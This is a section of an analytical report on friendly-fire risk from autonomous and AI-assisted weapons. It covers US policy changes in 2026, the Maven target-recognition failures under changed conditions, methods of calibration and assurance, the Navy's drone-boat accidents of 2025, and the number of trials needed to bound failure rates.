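The argument for a numerical target is that people can check it. An infantry commander who knows that a weapon may fire on one friendly vehicle in 10,000 can decide whether to work beside it, and programme managers have to admit when they miss the target. Without a number, officials under pressure to field a weapon can decide after the tests that whatever it achieved is acceptable.

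The argument against a universal limit is that the same number would mean different things for different weapons, and even for the same weapon in different places. At one mistaken engagement per 10,000 friendly tracks, a remote base with 100 such tracks a day could expect one about every 100 days, while a busy airfield with 2,000 a day could expect one every five days. The choice of unit also matters, as it does under MIL-STD-882. Patriot's 2003 record looks very poor when measured per engagement but very good per friendly sortie. A strict universal limit could also exclude a weapon that would save many more friendly troops than it harmed, and programmes might meet the limit by testing in easy conditions.

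These are good arguments against putting a single figure in the directive, but much weaker ones against making each programme state its own before testing begins. The programme would also state the figure's unit, the expected mix of friendly and enemy objects, and a matching figure for attackers missed. Senior reviewers could then debate whether the figures were acceptable for that weapon. The directive does not prevent reviewers from asking for this information now, but it does not require them to.

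### NSPM-11 and Senator Gallego's letter

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* noted that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

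The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this is very demanding for a learned component. The memorandum also orders agencies to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, a month after the deadline for revising the directive. The department could therefore have to revise its weapons policy before it has the test methods the policy would rely on.

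A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that an update that significantly weakened safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against US troops by autonomous weapons, by semi-autonomous weapons, or through AI targeting recommendations. The recommendations matter because the 2023 directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Software that only labels a track on a separate command network could mislead a crew without counting as a weapon.

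Gallego also warned of sabotage. If a US weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that country might restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An adversary could therefore gain more by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies than by destroying it. He asked the department to say by 26 June whether it had assessed this risk and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory.

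No published revision of the directive could be found as of early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Hegseth answered the letter.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or shoot down drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that approvers must now treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* gives more detail. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If testing points to low or manageable risk, approvers are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once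 the necessary information arrives. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

The case for the memo is that slow approval also gets people killed. A weapon still awaiting approval cannot stop a drone like the one that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Глава Пентагона поручил ускорить внедрение в армию систем борьбы с БПЛА*, Hegseth argued that approvals often get stuck in slow, sequential and disconnected procedures that put troops at risk. If four services each review the same jammer for the same use, the fourth review will probably find little that the first three missed.

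The memo could improve safety by having the task force keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved precautions. South African gunners died at Lohatla after a similar gun had failed in another country and nobody had told their army. A shared store would make it less likely that one US service fails to warn another. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not change the rules for using these systems or authorise compromises to the safety of service members or the public.

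The main objection is that a short process can miss the rare errors that cause friendly fire. Gallego warned in June against compressing tests and evaluation, though he was writing about the directive, before the memo existed. "Low or manageable risk" may only mean that nothing went wrong in a few easy trials. The same weapon can also become more dangerous when it moves to a base with different friendly aircraft overhead, even if its software stays the same. An approver might count that move as a new use or a material change, but a commander in a hurry has reason to argue that it is neither. When several services rely on one review, a mistake in it affects them all.

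The reviews that the memo speeds up are particularly important for counter-drone weapons, because many of those weapons can skip senior review. A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base fits the directive's exemption for local defence, and some jammers fit the exemption for non-lethal force. For such weapons, the ordinary safety, legal and radio-spectrum approvals make up most of the checks before troops receive them. Even the spectrum approval is partly a safety check, since a jammer that disrupts friendly radios or drones can leave soldiers unaware of where their own side is.

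The memo also makes refusal more awkward than approval. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), a corrected copy dated 5 November tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The department's announcement does not mention a matching signed explanation for approvals. Officials probably had too little reason to hurry before, but if only delays and denials create a record that superiors will read, officials will tend to approve even when they should not.

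How long to test a new weapon depends on how dangerous it is to wait for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weapon would prevent one death from drones every two months, so three more months of testing would mean 1.5 more deaths. Suppose also that a hidden fault, if there is one, would kill six friendly soldiers before anyone corrected it, and that the extra testing would have an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the fault exists, the testing would save 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 lives on average, so it is worth the delay only if the chance of such a fault is above 1.5/4.8, or about 31 percent.

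At a quieter base, where the weapon would prevent one death every 20 months, the same delay would lead to only 0.15 deaths on average. Testing would then be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were above about 3 percent. The case for fast approval is therefore much stronger at a base in Kuwait under Iranian attack than at one in the United States, where unauthorised drones have mainly raised fears of spying. Yet Vincent described the memo as aimed at military bases, critical infrastructure and other assets in the United States. A surprise attack there could quickly strengthen the case for fast approval, and Hegseth may be right to prepare for one. But bases there also have a lot of friendly and civilian air traffic nearby, which makes a mistake more dangerous.

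Interim approval can be a good compromise if its conditions are strict. A commander could be allowed to use a new gun only in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, or to use only the system's sensors and jammer while tests of the gun continue. The approval should expire on a fixed date unless the missing evidence has arrived. Without an expiry date, units will come to depend on the weapon, and withdrawing it will seem riskier than keeping it.

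### British rules and shared battlefields

Britain organises its policy around AI instead of autonomy in weapons. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry's work and sets out how projects should apply its ethical principles throughout a system's life. Reliability is one of those principles. The publication also calls for senior officers specifically responsible for AI in the different parts of the organisation.

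The difference in scope affects what gets checked. JSP 936 covers a learned component that labels tracks for a human gunner, even in an unarmed command system, because the component is AI. Directive 3000.09 might not cover it, although other American policies on AI would. The Harpy, by contrast, is clearly an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but the ministry might not regard its radar-matching software as AI. Britain would then have to rely on its other rules for weapons.

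Neither country's approval establishes that a weapon is safe for the other's troops. Suppose a US counter-drone gun mistakes American drones for attackers once in 1,000 flights and British drones, on which its developers never tested it, once in 50. In an exercise with 500 American flights and 100 British ones, the gun would misidentify an average of 0.5 American drones and two British ones. British drones would make up a sixth of the flights but four-fifths of the mistakes. The gun would still meet an American requirement that counted only American drones.

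The 2023 directive partly addresses this. It makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for writing guidance on autonomous weapons for operations with allies, and it requires senior reviewers to consider the risk to anyone who is not a target. But it does not specifically require tests with allied equipment. MIL-STD-882 gives American users a say in accepting serious risks, but the directive does not extend this to allies.

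Allies would need to exchange detailed information before putting such weapons near each other's troops. A British commander beside an American gun should know which British vehicles and aircraft its developers tested it on, where and when it may fire automatically, and what it does if IFF or the radio link fails. Governments may be reluctant to share this because it would also help an enemy deceive the weapon. If they refuse, it is safer to keep the weapon's automatic mode off wherever allied forces may pass. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was missing its Mode 1 codes, and new approval rules in either country would not by themselves have corrected that.

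## Target-recognition software that failed outside its training conditions

Software that learned to recognise objects from example images has failed in real tests when the images changed, whereas the American gun that mistook British drones for attackers was hypothetical. Publicly available figures from two American programmes give some idea of how far performance can fall. Both programmes used the software to find objects in images, not to fire at them.

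### The Air Force test described in 2021

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time.

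Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said. He may have meant that its average confidence score was 90 percent, or that it reported high confidence in 90 percent of cases. Either way, an operator relying on the score would have expected far more correct answers than the program gave. Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should keep working on such software.

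The change between the two conditions involved a new sensor, a new angle and a different number of missiles, though Defense One called it a "subtle tweak". Outsiders can't tell which of these differences caused the failure. Simpson did not name the software, say how many images the test used, or specify whether the errors were missed missiles, false alarms or wrong labels. If the test had only 20 images, 25 percent would mean five correct answers, and a repeat could easily have produced two or eight.

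### Maven in desert, snow and jungle

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Maven now combines satellite images, radar and other data on one map, with possible targets outlined in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. People review the output and authorise any strike. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere.

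*Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, made more figures public. According to the review *Point, click, destroy* (2026), software that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

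In Bateman and Manson's interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson said that after Russia's invasion in 2022, the Americans collected new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. The software then started to find the tanks heading for Kyiv. But long after that, according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a map of an area 10 kilometres by 10 would contain 1,000 incorrect detections.

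These accounts do not give the number of images or define success, so their percentages are hard to compare. For Maven's first deployment, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gave an accuracy of about 80 percent a week after combat trials began, while Lawfare reported that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. One report may be mistaken, but they could both be true if they defined accuracy differently. If a scene contains 100 people and vehicles, the software might find 80 of them but also mistake 100 rocks and trees for people or vehicles. It would then have found 80 percent of the real objects, but about 56 percent of its detections would be wrong.

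The human analysts' 84 percent warrants similar caution, because nobody has published their success rate in jungle or snow, where people might also do worse. The software can also be much faster than people. Shortly before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

None of these figures measures how often Maven mistook friendly forces for enemies. Finding a tank is a different task from deciding whose it is, and the error rate for the second could be higher or lower.

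The most recent results come from tests at sea. Developers collected a large set of images of Chinese ships and adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones. In a demonstration in the summer of 2025, the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on these drones, partly because the software was difficult to adapt to many different types of drone. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt its tracking of a ship. Officials had argued to her that more risk is acceptable at sea because a miss hits water, but this argument is weaker when friendly ships are nearby.

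### How distribution shift happens

A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images to train. The network can learn from anything in those images that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the vehicle. If most of the enemy tanks stand on sand and most of the friendly ones on grass, the network may learn to tell them apart by the ground. Developers usually test it on images held back from the same collection. The ground predicts the label in those images too, so the test score is high and the problem appears only when friendly tanks drive onto sand.

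Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can give too much confidence because it assumes that most future data will resemble past data. A short calculation shows why. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

*A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …*

where *a* is the accuracy in each condition and *w* is that condition's share of the images. Suppose a recogniser is right 95 percent of the time in desert and 60 percent in snow. On a test set that is 90 percent desert and 10 percent snow, it scores 91.5 percent. In a winter campaign with the proportions reversed, it scores 63.5 percent, although nobody has changed the software. Separate results for each condition would have warned the developers. For a condition that is missing from the test set altogether, *a* is unknown, and no amount of arithmetic will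 supply it.

Several kinds of change can endanger friendly forces:

- **Missing allied vehicles.** If the software has learned only American and enemy types, it has to fit a British vehicle into one of them, and an enemy type may be the closest match.
- **Captured or shared equipment.** The same tank may serve on both sides, as Soviet models did in 1991. More pictures of the tank will not help, because its appearance no longer indicates its side. The software needs other evidence, such as location or an IFF reply.
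- **Camouflage and additions.** Nets and branches hide a vehicle's outline, and so do the cages that crews weld on as protection from drones. Friendly crews add these things too, often without telling whoever trained the software.
- **Damage.** A tank without its turret lacks the part that best distinguishes it from other vehicles.
- **Weather.** Snow covers markings and changes the background. Rain cools metal, so a thermal camera shows less contrast between a vehicle and the ground.
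- **A new sensor.** Another camera may differ in resolution, wavelength or viewing angle. Even an update to the software that sharpens its images can change what the recogniser receives.

Collecting more data to fix this is hard because good pictures of enemy equipment are scarce. Defense One noted that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to photograph from many angles than Russian or Chinese missiles, so developers increasingly add artificial images generated from real ones. These can supply missing angles and weather, but they can also repeat the mistakes of whoever modelled the vehicle. Manson found that some data had been lost because the hard drives on American submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after each mission.

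An army can, however, photograph its own vehicles whenever it likes and ask its allies for pictures of theirs. If target-recognition software was never trained on images of an ally's main troop carrier, that gap is hard to excuse, because someone could have closed it in a few days.

### What a confidence score measures

A recogniser typically produces a raw score for each category it knows and converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula, called softmax, is

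*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]*

where *zᵢ* is the raw score for category *i*. Suppose the only categories are enemy tank, enemy truck and friendly tank, and an unfamiliar allied vehicle gets raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. The formula turns these into 98 percent for enemy tank, about 2 percent for enemy truck and less than 1 percent for friendly tank. The 98 percent means only that "enemy tank" fits much better than the other two. The formula has no place for "none of these", and it would divide 100 percent among the same three categories if the picture showed a tractor.

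An unusual input can even increase the network's confidence. If the vehicle has an exaggerated feature that the network associates with enemy tanks, such as a very long gun, the raw scores may move further apart. Doubling them to 12, 4 and 2 raises the confidence for "enemy tank" to 99.96 percent.

Ellis and colleagues distinguish two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more data cannot remove, like the result of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. If a vehicle three kilometres away covers only six pixels, a recogniser's uncertainty about it is largely aleatoric, because the picture lacks detail. If the picture is sharp but shows an unknown allied vehicle, the uncertainty is epistemic. An ordinary confidence score often drops for the distant vehicle but may stay high for the unknown one.

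### Approved operating conditions and gaps in the data

The simplest protection is to use the recogniser only in conditions where it has passed its tests. Its approval would list the terrain, weather, light, sensors, viewing angles and vehicle types it covers. An approval for Afghanistan would then not have covered the Philippines, and the Air Force's program would have needed a new approval for the overhead sensor.

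Before they draw up the list, developers can check how well their data cover it. Suppose they want to cover four terrains, five kinds of weather, three levels of light, four distances, six viewing angles, three sensors and ten vehicle types. That makes 43,200 combinations. A set of 10,000 images could cover at most 23 percent of them, even if every image showed a different combination. In practice, the images would cluster in the combinations that are easiest to collect. Developers can exclude some of the missing combinations from the approval, collect images for others, and argue that the rest are similar enough to conditions they have tested. They need evidence for that similarity, because a change that looks small to a person may still greatly affect the network's accuracy.

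A coverage check can find gaps only in the categories that somebody listed. A team could cover every type of weather and still forget spray on the lens. Conditions can also change during a mission. A robot can use a thermometer and a clock to detect that it is now too cold or dark for the conditions it was approved for, but its instruments won't detect that an allied battalion with different vehicles has just moved in nearby. Headquarters has to pass that on, and the Patriot and Gettysburg cases show how easily such information can fail to arrive.

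### Calibration and refusal

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Developers check this on labelled images that they did not use in training. If the software is overconfident, they commonly divide all the raw scores by the same number before applying the formula. Dividing scores of 6, 2 and 1 by two, for instance, lowers the confidence in "enemy tank" from 98 to 82 percent. The correction does not change the answer. Like the accuracy figure, it holds only for conditions similar to those in the images used to set it.

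With calibrated scores, designers can let the software refuse to classify when its confidence is too low. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Ellis and colleagues describe cost-sensitive learning, which accounts for some errors being worse than others. In their example, a car that stops unnecessarily probably does less harm than one that hits a pedestrian. If a commander considers labeling a friend as an enemy 20 times as bad as missing an enemy, the software should label a vehicle as an enemy only when its confidence is above 20/21, or about 95 percent.

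Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser is shown 800 friendly vehicles and 200 enemy ones. It labels 200 vehicles as enemies, 100 of them with 99 percent confidence, 50 with 90 percent and 50 with 60 percent. Because it is well calibrated, 99, 45 and 30 of the vehicles in these three groups are enemies, and the other 26 are friendly. It has also mislabelled 26 enemy vehicles as friendly.

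If the recogniser labels a vehicle as an enemy only when it is at least 80 percent confident, the number of friends labelled as enemies falls from 26 to six, but the number of enemies missed rises from 26 to 56. At a threshold of 95 percent, it labels only one friend as an enemy but misses 101 enemies, just over half of them. If there is time, an operator could examine the 100 vehicles then left unlabelled and recover some of the 75 enemies among them.

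Suppose an allied unit arrives with 40 vehicles of a type missing from the training data, and the recogniser labels 30 of them as enemies with 99 percent confidence. The last column below shows the result.

| Rule | Enemies missed, of 200 | Friends labelled as enemies | The same, after the allied unit arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 26 | 26 | 56 |
| Refuse below 80% | 56 | 6 | 36 |
| Refuse below 95% | 101 | 1 | 31 |

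Even with the strictest rule, the recogniser now labels more friends as enemies than it did before, when it never refused to label a vehicle. Of the 130 vehicles it labels as enemies with 99 percent confidence, only 99, or 76 percent, are enemies. Raising the threshold above 99 percent would remove the allied vehicles, but it would also remove every remaining enemy. Recalibrating on the original images would not help either, because none shows the new vehicle.

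A much cheaper test would reveal the problem. Before the operation, with the gun unloaded, the allied unit could drive its vehicles past the sensor at several distances and angles, by day and by night. If the screen shows 30 enemy tanks, the commander will know not to rely on the recogniser near that unit.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A separate monitor can check whether an image resembles the training data. It may compare the image itself, or the values the image produces inside the network, with those from the training images. If the difference is too large, the monitor withholds the label, even if the recogniser's confidence score is high. Another method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. However, networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct label than it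 appears.

Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of unfamiliar vehicles and, by mistake, 5 percent of familiar ones. In the example above, it would catch about 27 of the 30 allied vehicles labelled as enemies, reducing the number of friendly vehicles in danger under the strictest rule from 31 to about four. It would also needlessly flag about 50 of the original 1,000 vehicles, and someone would have to check them.

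That is probably too optimistic, because the allied vehicles that the recogniser confuses with enemy tanks are likely to be those that look most like them, and these are also the hardest for a monitor to recognise as new. If the monitor caught only half of the 30, about 16 friendly vehicles would still be in danger. A monitor of this kind is almost useless against captured equipment, because a familiar tank still looks familiar when it has a different crew.

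Testers can measure how well a monitor works by leaving some vehicle types out of the training data and counting how many it flags. They should leave out friendly types that resemble enemy ones, because a monitor that detects only obviously different objects, such as buses and cows, would do well in an easy test but wouldn't protect friendly forces.

### When the enemy chooses the input

An average success rate measures how well software performs when conditions occur by chance, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which it fails. Suppose a recogniser faces 100 equally common conditions and is always right in 99 of them and always wrong in the last. Its average accuracy is 99 percent, but its accuracy falls to zero against an enemy who has found the last condition and can reproduce it.

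Ellis and colleagues note that learned models are prone to fail when their input changes slightly, whether through sensor noise or a deliberate attack. An enemy may make its own vehicles look friendly or uninteresting so that they can get close enough to attack. It may also try to make friendly vehicles look hostile so that the weapon fires on them. If the software can refuse to answer, an enemy who cannot make it give a wrong answer may still be able to cause so many refusals that the weapon stops defending anyone.

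Testers therefore need to report the worst results they can find as well as the average. A separate team should try to deceive the recogniser, with a fixed budget and as much knowledge of the system as a real enemy might gain by capturing one. If the team fails, that is stronger evidence about the methods it tried than about those an enemy may invent later. A second type of sensor can make deception harder if the same trick does not work on both. Designers could also require evidence from outside the image, such as reported friendly positions, before the weapon treats anything as hostile.

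### Building an assurance case

None of these measures is enough alone, so engineers need to show how they fit together. They can do this with an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For a recogniser on an armed robot, the main claim might be that, within its approved operating conditions, a wrong label will cause the robot to fire at a friendly vehicle at most once in 1,000 encounters. Several smaller claims would support this one.

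| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser rarely labels listed friendly vehicles as enemies | Test results for every vehicle type in every approved condition | A new allied vehicle or a replacement camera |
| Its confidence matches its success rate | Calibration checks on images kept out of training | Terrain or weather missing from those images |
| The monitor withholds labels from unfamiliar vehicles | Tests with vehicle types deliberately left out of training | An unfamiliar vehicle that closely resembles an enemy one |
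| The weapon does not fire without a label | Tests of the link between recogniser and weapon | A software update that changes this link |

The assumptions in the argument have to be explicit, such as that the list of friendly vehicles is complete and that neither side is using captured tanks. An assurance case is most useful here, because a reviewer can ask whether those assumptions are true where the robot is going. The evidence still has to be strong enough, and establishing an error rate as low as one in 1,000 takes thousands of trials. A team that wants approval can also write a persuasive case around weak tests, so the reviewers should not depend on the programme for their jobs.

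Ellis and colleagues assign the techniques for gathering such evidence to the ordinary stages of an engineering project. During development, engineers can train the software to treat some errors as worse than others and to estimate its own uncertainty. During acquisition, testers measure the finished system. Once it is in service, monitoring shows whether it still performs as it did in the tests. A programme can therefore use new methods without replacing its whole process. This arrangement does not establish how well any of the techniques work, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that no framework exists for comparing how thorough and effective the techniques are.

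In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) tried to calculate the probability that a claim about a system is true, and to update that probability while the system runs. Their example was an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway, and the claim was that it stays within two metres of the centreline. A neural network with more than two million adjustable parameters uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. They write the assurance measure as *Pr(|CTEₐ| < 2 m)*, where *CTEₐ* is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline.

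They calculated this probability with a second model, built from flight-simulator runs in clear and overcast weather at different times of day. The model divides the runway's width into nine intervals and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each, using the current image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's earlier position. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven intervals within two metres of the centreline. The model can also forecast this measure a short time ahead, which could allow the aircraft to slow down or stop before it leaves the safe area.

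The model also includes a monitor for unfamiliar images, because earlier work had shown that the network was vulnerable to them. When the monitor flags an image, the model stops relying on it to estimate the aircraft's position. If the observations are unlike the data used to build the model, it spreads its probability evenly over the possible positions. The Air Force's program, by contrast, kept reporting high confidence when its input changed. But seven of the model's nine position intervals are within the two-metre limit, so an even spread still puts 78 percent of the probability there. An alarm set to sound when that probability fell below 75 percent would therefore give no warning when the model had no information about the aircraft's position. Engineers have to take into account how the intervals are drawn when they set the alarm level.

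This method would be harder to apply to a target recogniser. The simulator provided the aircraft's true position, so Asaadi and colleagues could check each estimate against it. In battle, a vehicle's true identity may become clear only after somebody has fired at it, if at all. Unlike a runway, a vehicle can also move and be disguised to deceive the camera. Still, a weapon could calculate a similar measure for the claim that a vehicle is hostile, and fire only after that measure had stayed high for several seconds.

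Asaadi and colleagues point out that a change to the system or its learned components can invalidate an accepted assurance case. They suggest revising this written argument between missions, when people have time to examine it. Overnight retraining, like Maven's in 2022, would require a revision every morning if the recogniser controlled a gun near friendly troops. A commander who cannot wait for tests of the retrained version could keep using the previous one, whose faults are better known, and use the new one only to suggest targets to an operator.

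## The US Navy's drone-boat accidents of 2025 and how much testing is enough

In 2025, two US Navy trials of uncrewed boats off California ended in accidents. In June a drone boat under tow started its engine and capsized the crewed boat pulling it, and in July one drone boat ran into another. Neither accident involved a weapon, and nobody is known to have been badly hurt. But trials should show that such failures are rare before these boats work beside sailors. An assurance case that claims at most one failure in 1,000 needs enough trials to support that number.

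### Two accidents in two months

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor. According to a Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the drone boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy called in the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol. The captain declined medical attention after the rescue.

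The Navy would not tell DefenseScoop whether a person had sent the command or a technical fault had caused it, or what type of boat was involved. Four people told Reuters that the boat came from BlackSea Technologies, a Baltimore company that makes a 16-foot boat called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

The July accident happened during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. Reuters, which obtained videos of it, reported that one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One of the boats came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic, which makes the Corsair. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.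 Nobody was aboard either boat, but no public information shows whether the moving boat would have avoided a stalled boat carrying sailors.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. That fits the Navy's account of an inadvertent command, but it comes from one anonymous source. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment.

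After the June accident, the Navy held a safety stand-down, a pause to review what went wrong, and said it was adding safety procedures. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The company supplied software that controlled some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Nobody has said publicly that this software caused the collision.

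MIL-STD-882 ranks procedures last among remedies. A cheap switch that physically disconnects the engine's starter during a tow would have been better, because it would block any start command, whether from a person or a program. The Navy has not said whether it fitted such a switch.

Both types of boat have since moved closer to combat. In July 2026 three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran (Barrett, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*, 2026). The GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise on 17 July (Military Times, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, 2026). These missions are evidence that the boats can do useful work, but there have been too few to tell us much about rare accidents. We can't calculate a rate from the two accidents either, because nobody has published how many tows and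 runs went well.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose that every trial has the same chance *p* of failure, and that no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. Testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

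*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 30 clean tows, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, and after 300, as high as about 1 percent.

To get the limit down to 1 in 1,000, testers need ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) trials, which rounds up to 2,995. A limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials. At eight tows a day, the first series would take just over a year and the second about a thousand years. MIL-STD-882 defines "improbable" as below 1 in a million, so testers cannot demonstrate that level for most weapons through live trials alone.

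The 95 percent means that a boat with a failure rate exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 95 percent of such test series. It is not the probability that the boat is safe enough. A boat can also meet the limit and still be likely to fail the test. A boat that fails once in 3,000 tows has a third of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tows. It would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90 percent chance of completing the test without a failure.

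If one failure occurs, the clean-run formula no longer applies. Testers must then find the value of *p* at which the chance of no failures or one failure is 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05*

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this raises the required number of trials from 2,995 to 4,742. The table gives the totals for other limits.

| Upper limit to show | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
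|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

A team has to choose its column before testing starts. If it extends the series after every failure until the numbers look acceptable, it will pass bad boats more than 5 percent of the time. If engineers correct the fault behind a failure, they have changed the boat, so strictly speaking the count has to start again.

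Similar reasoning shows how uncertain Patriot's 18 percent fratricide rate from 2003 is. The rate comes from two fratricides in 11 engagements, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 52 percent. Measured per friendly sortie, two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties give an interval of about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. By either measure, the rate was still uncertain by a factor of more than 20 after a month of war.

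### Why the formula flatters

Real trials are seldom independent. A boat might make 100 runs on each of 30 days without a failure. If the fault depends on something that changes from day to day, such as the swell or radio traffic, the team learns less than it would from 3,000 independent runs. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per day and *r* is the correlation between runs on the same day. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. Software makes the problem worse, because repeating an identical scenario often gives an identical result.

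Tests on a range also leave out much of what happens in battle. Suppose that a boat completes 2,995 clean trials without any jamming, but an enemy will jam it on one mission in 20. The trials put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate without jamming, but provide no information about the failure rate with it. If the boat fails whenever it is jammed, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.1 percent. Another million trials without jamming would barely reduce that figure.

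Test results can also become outdated when a boat's software or tasks change. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes, and drone-boat software changes often. If a company updates the software every two weeks and testers can run 100 trials a week, no version gets more than 200 trials, and the upper limit on its failure rate never falls below 1.5 percent. Military Times quoted the commander of a GARC unit as saying that the boat was designed for a "limited skill set" and that her unit had adapted it to do escort and surveillance as well. Trials without failures on the old tasks are weak evidence of how the boat will behave beside a ship it is escorting.

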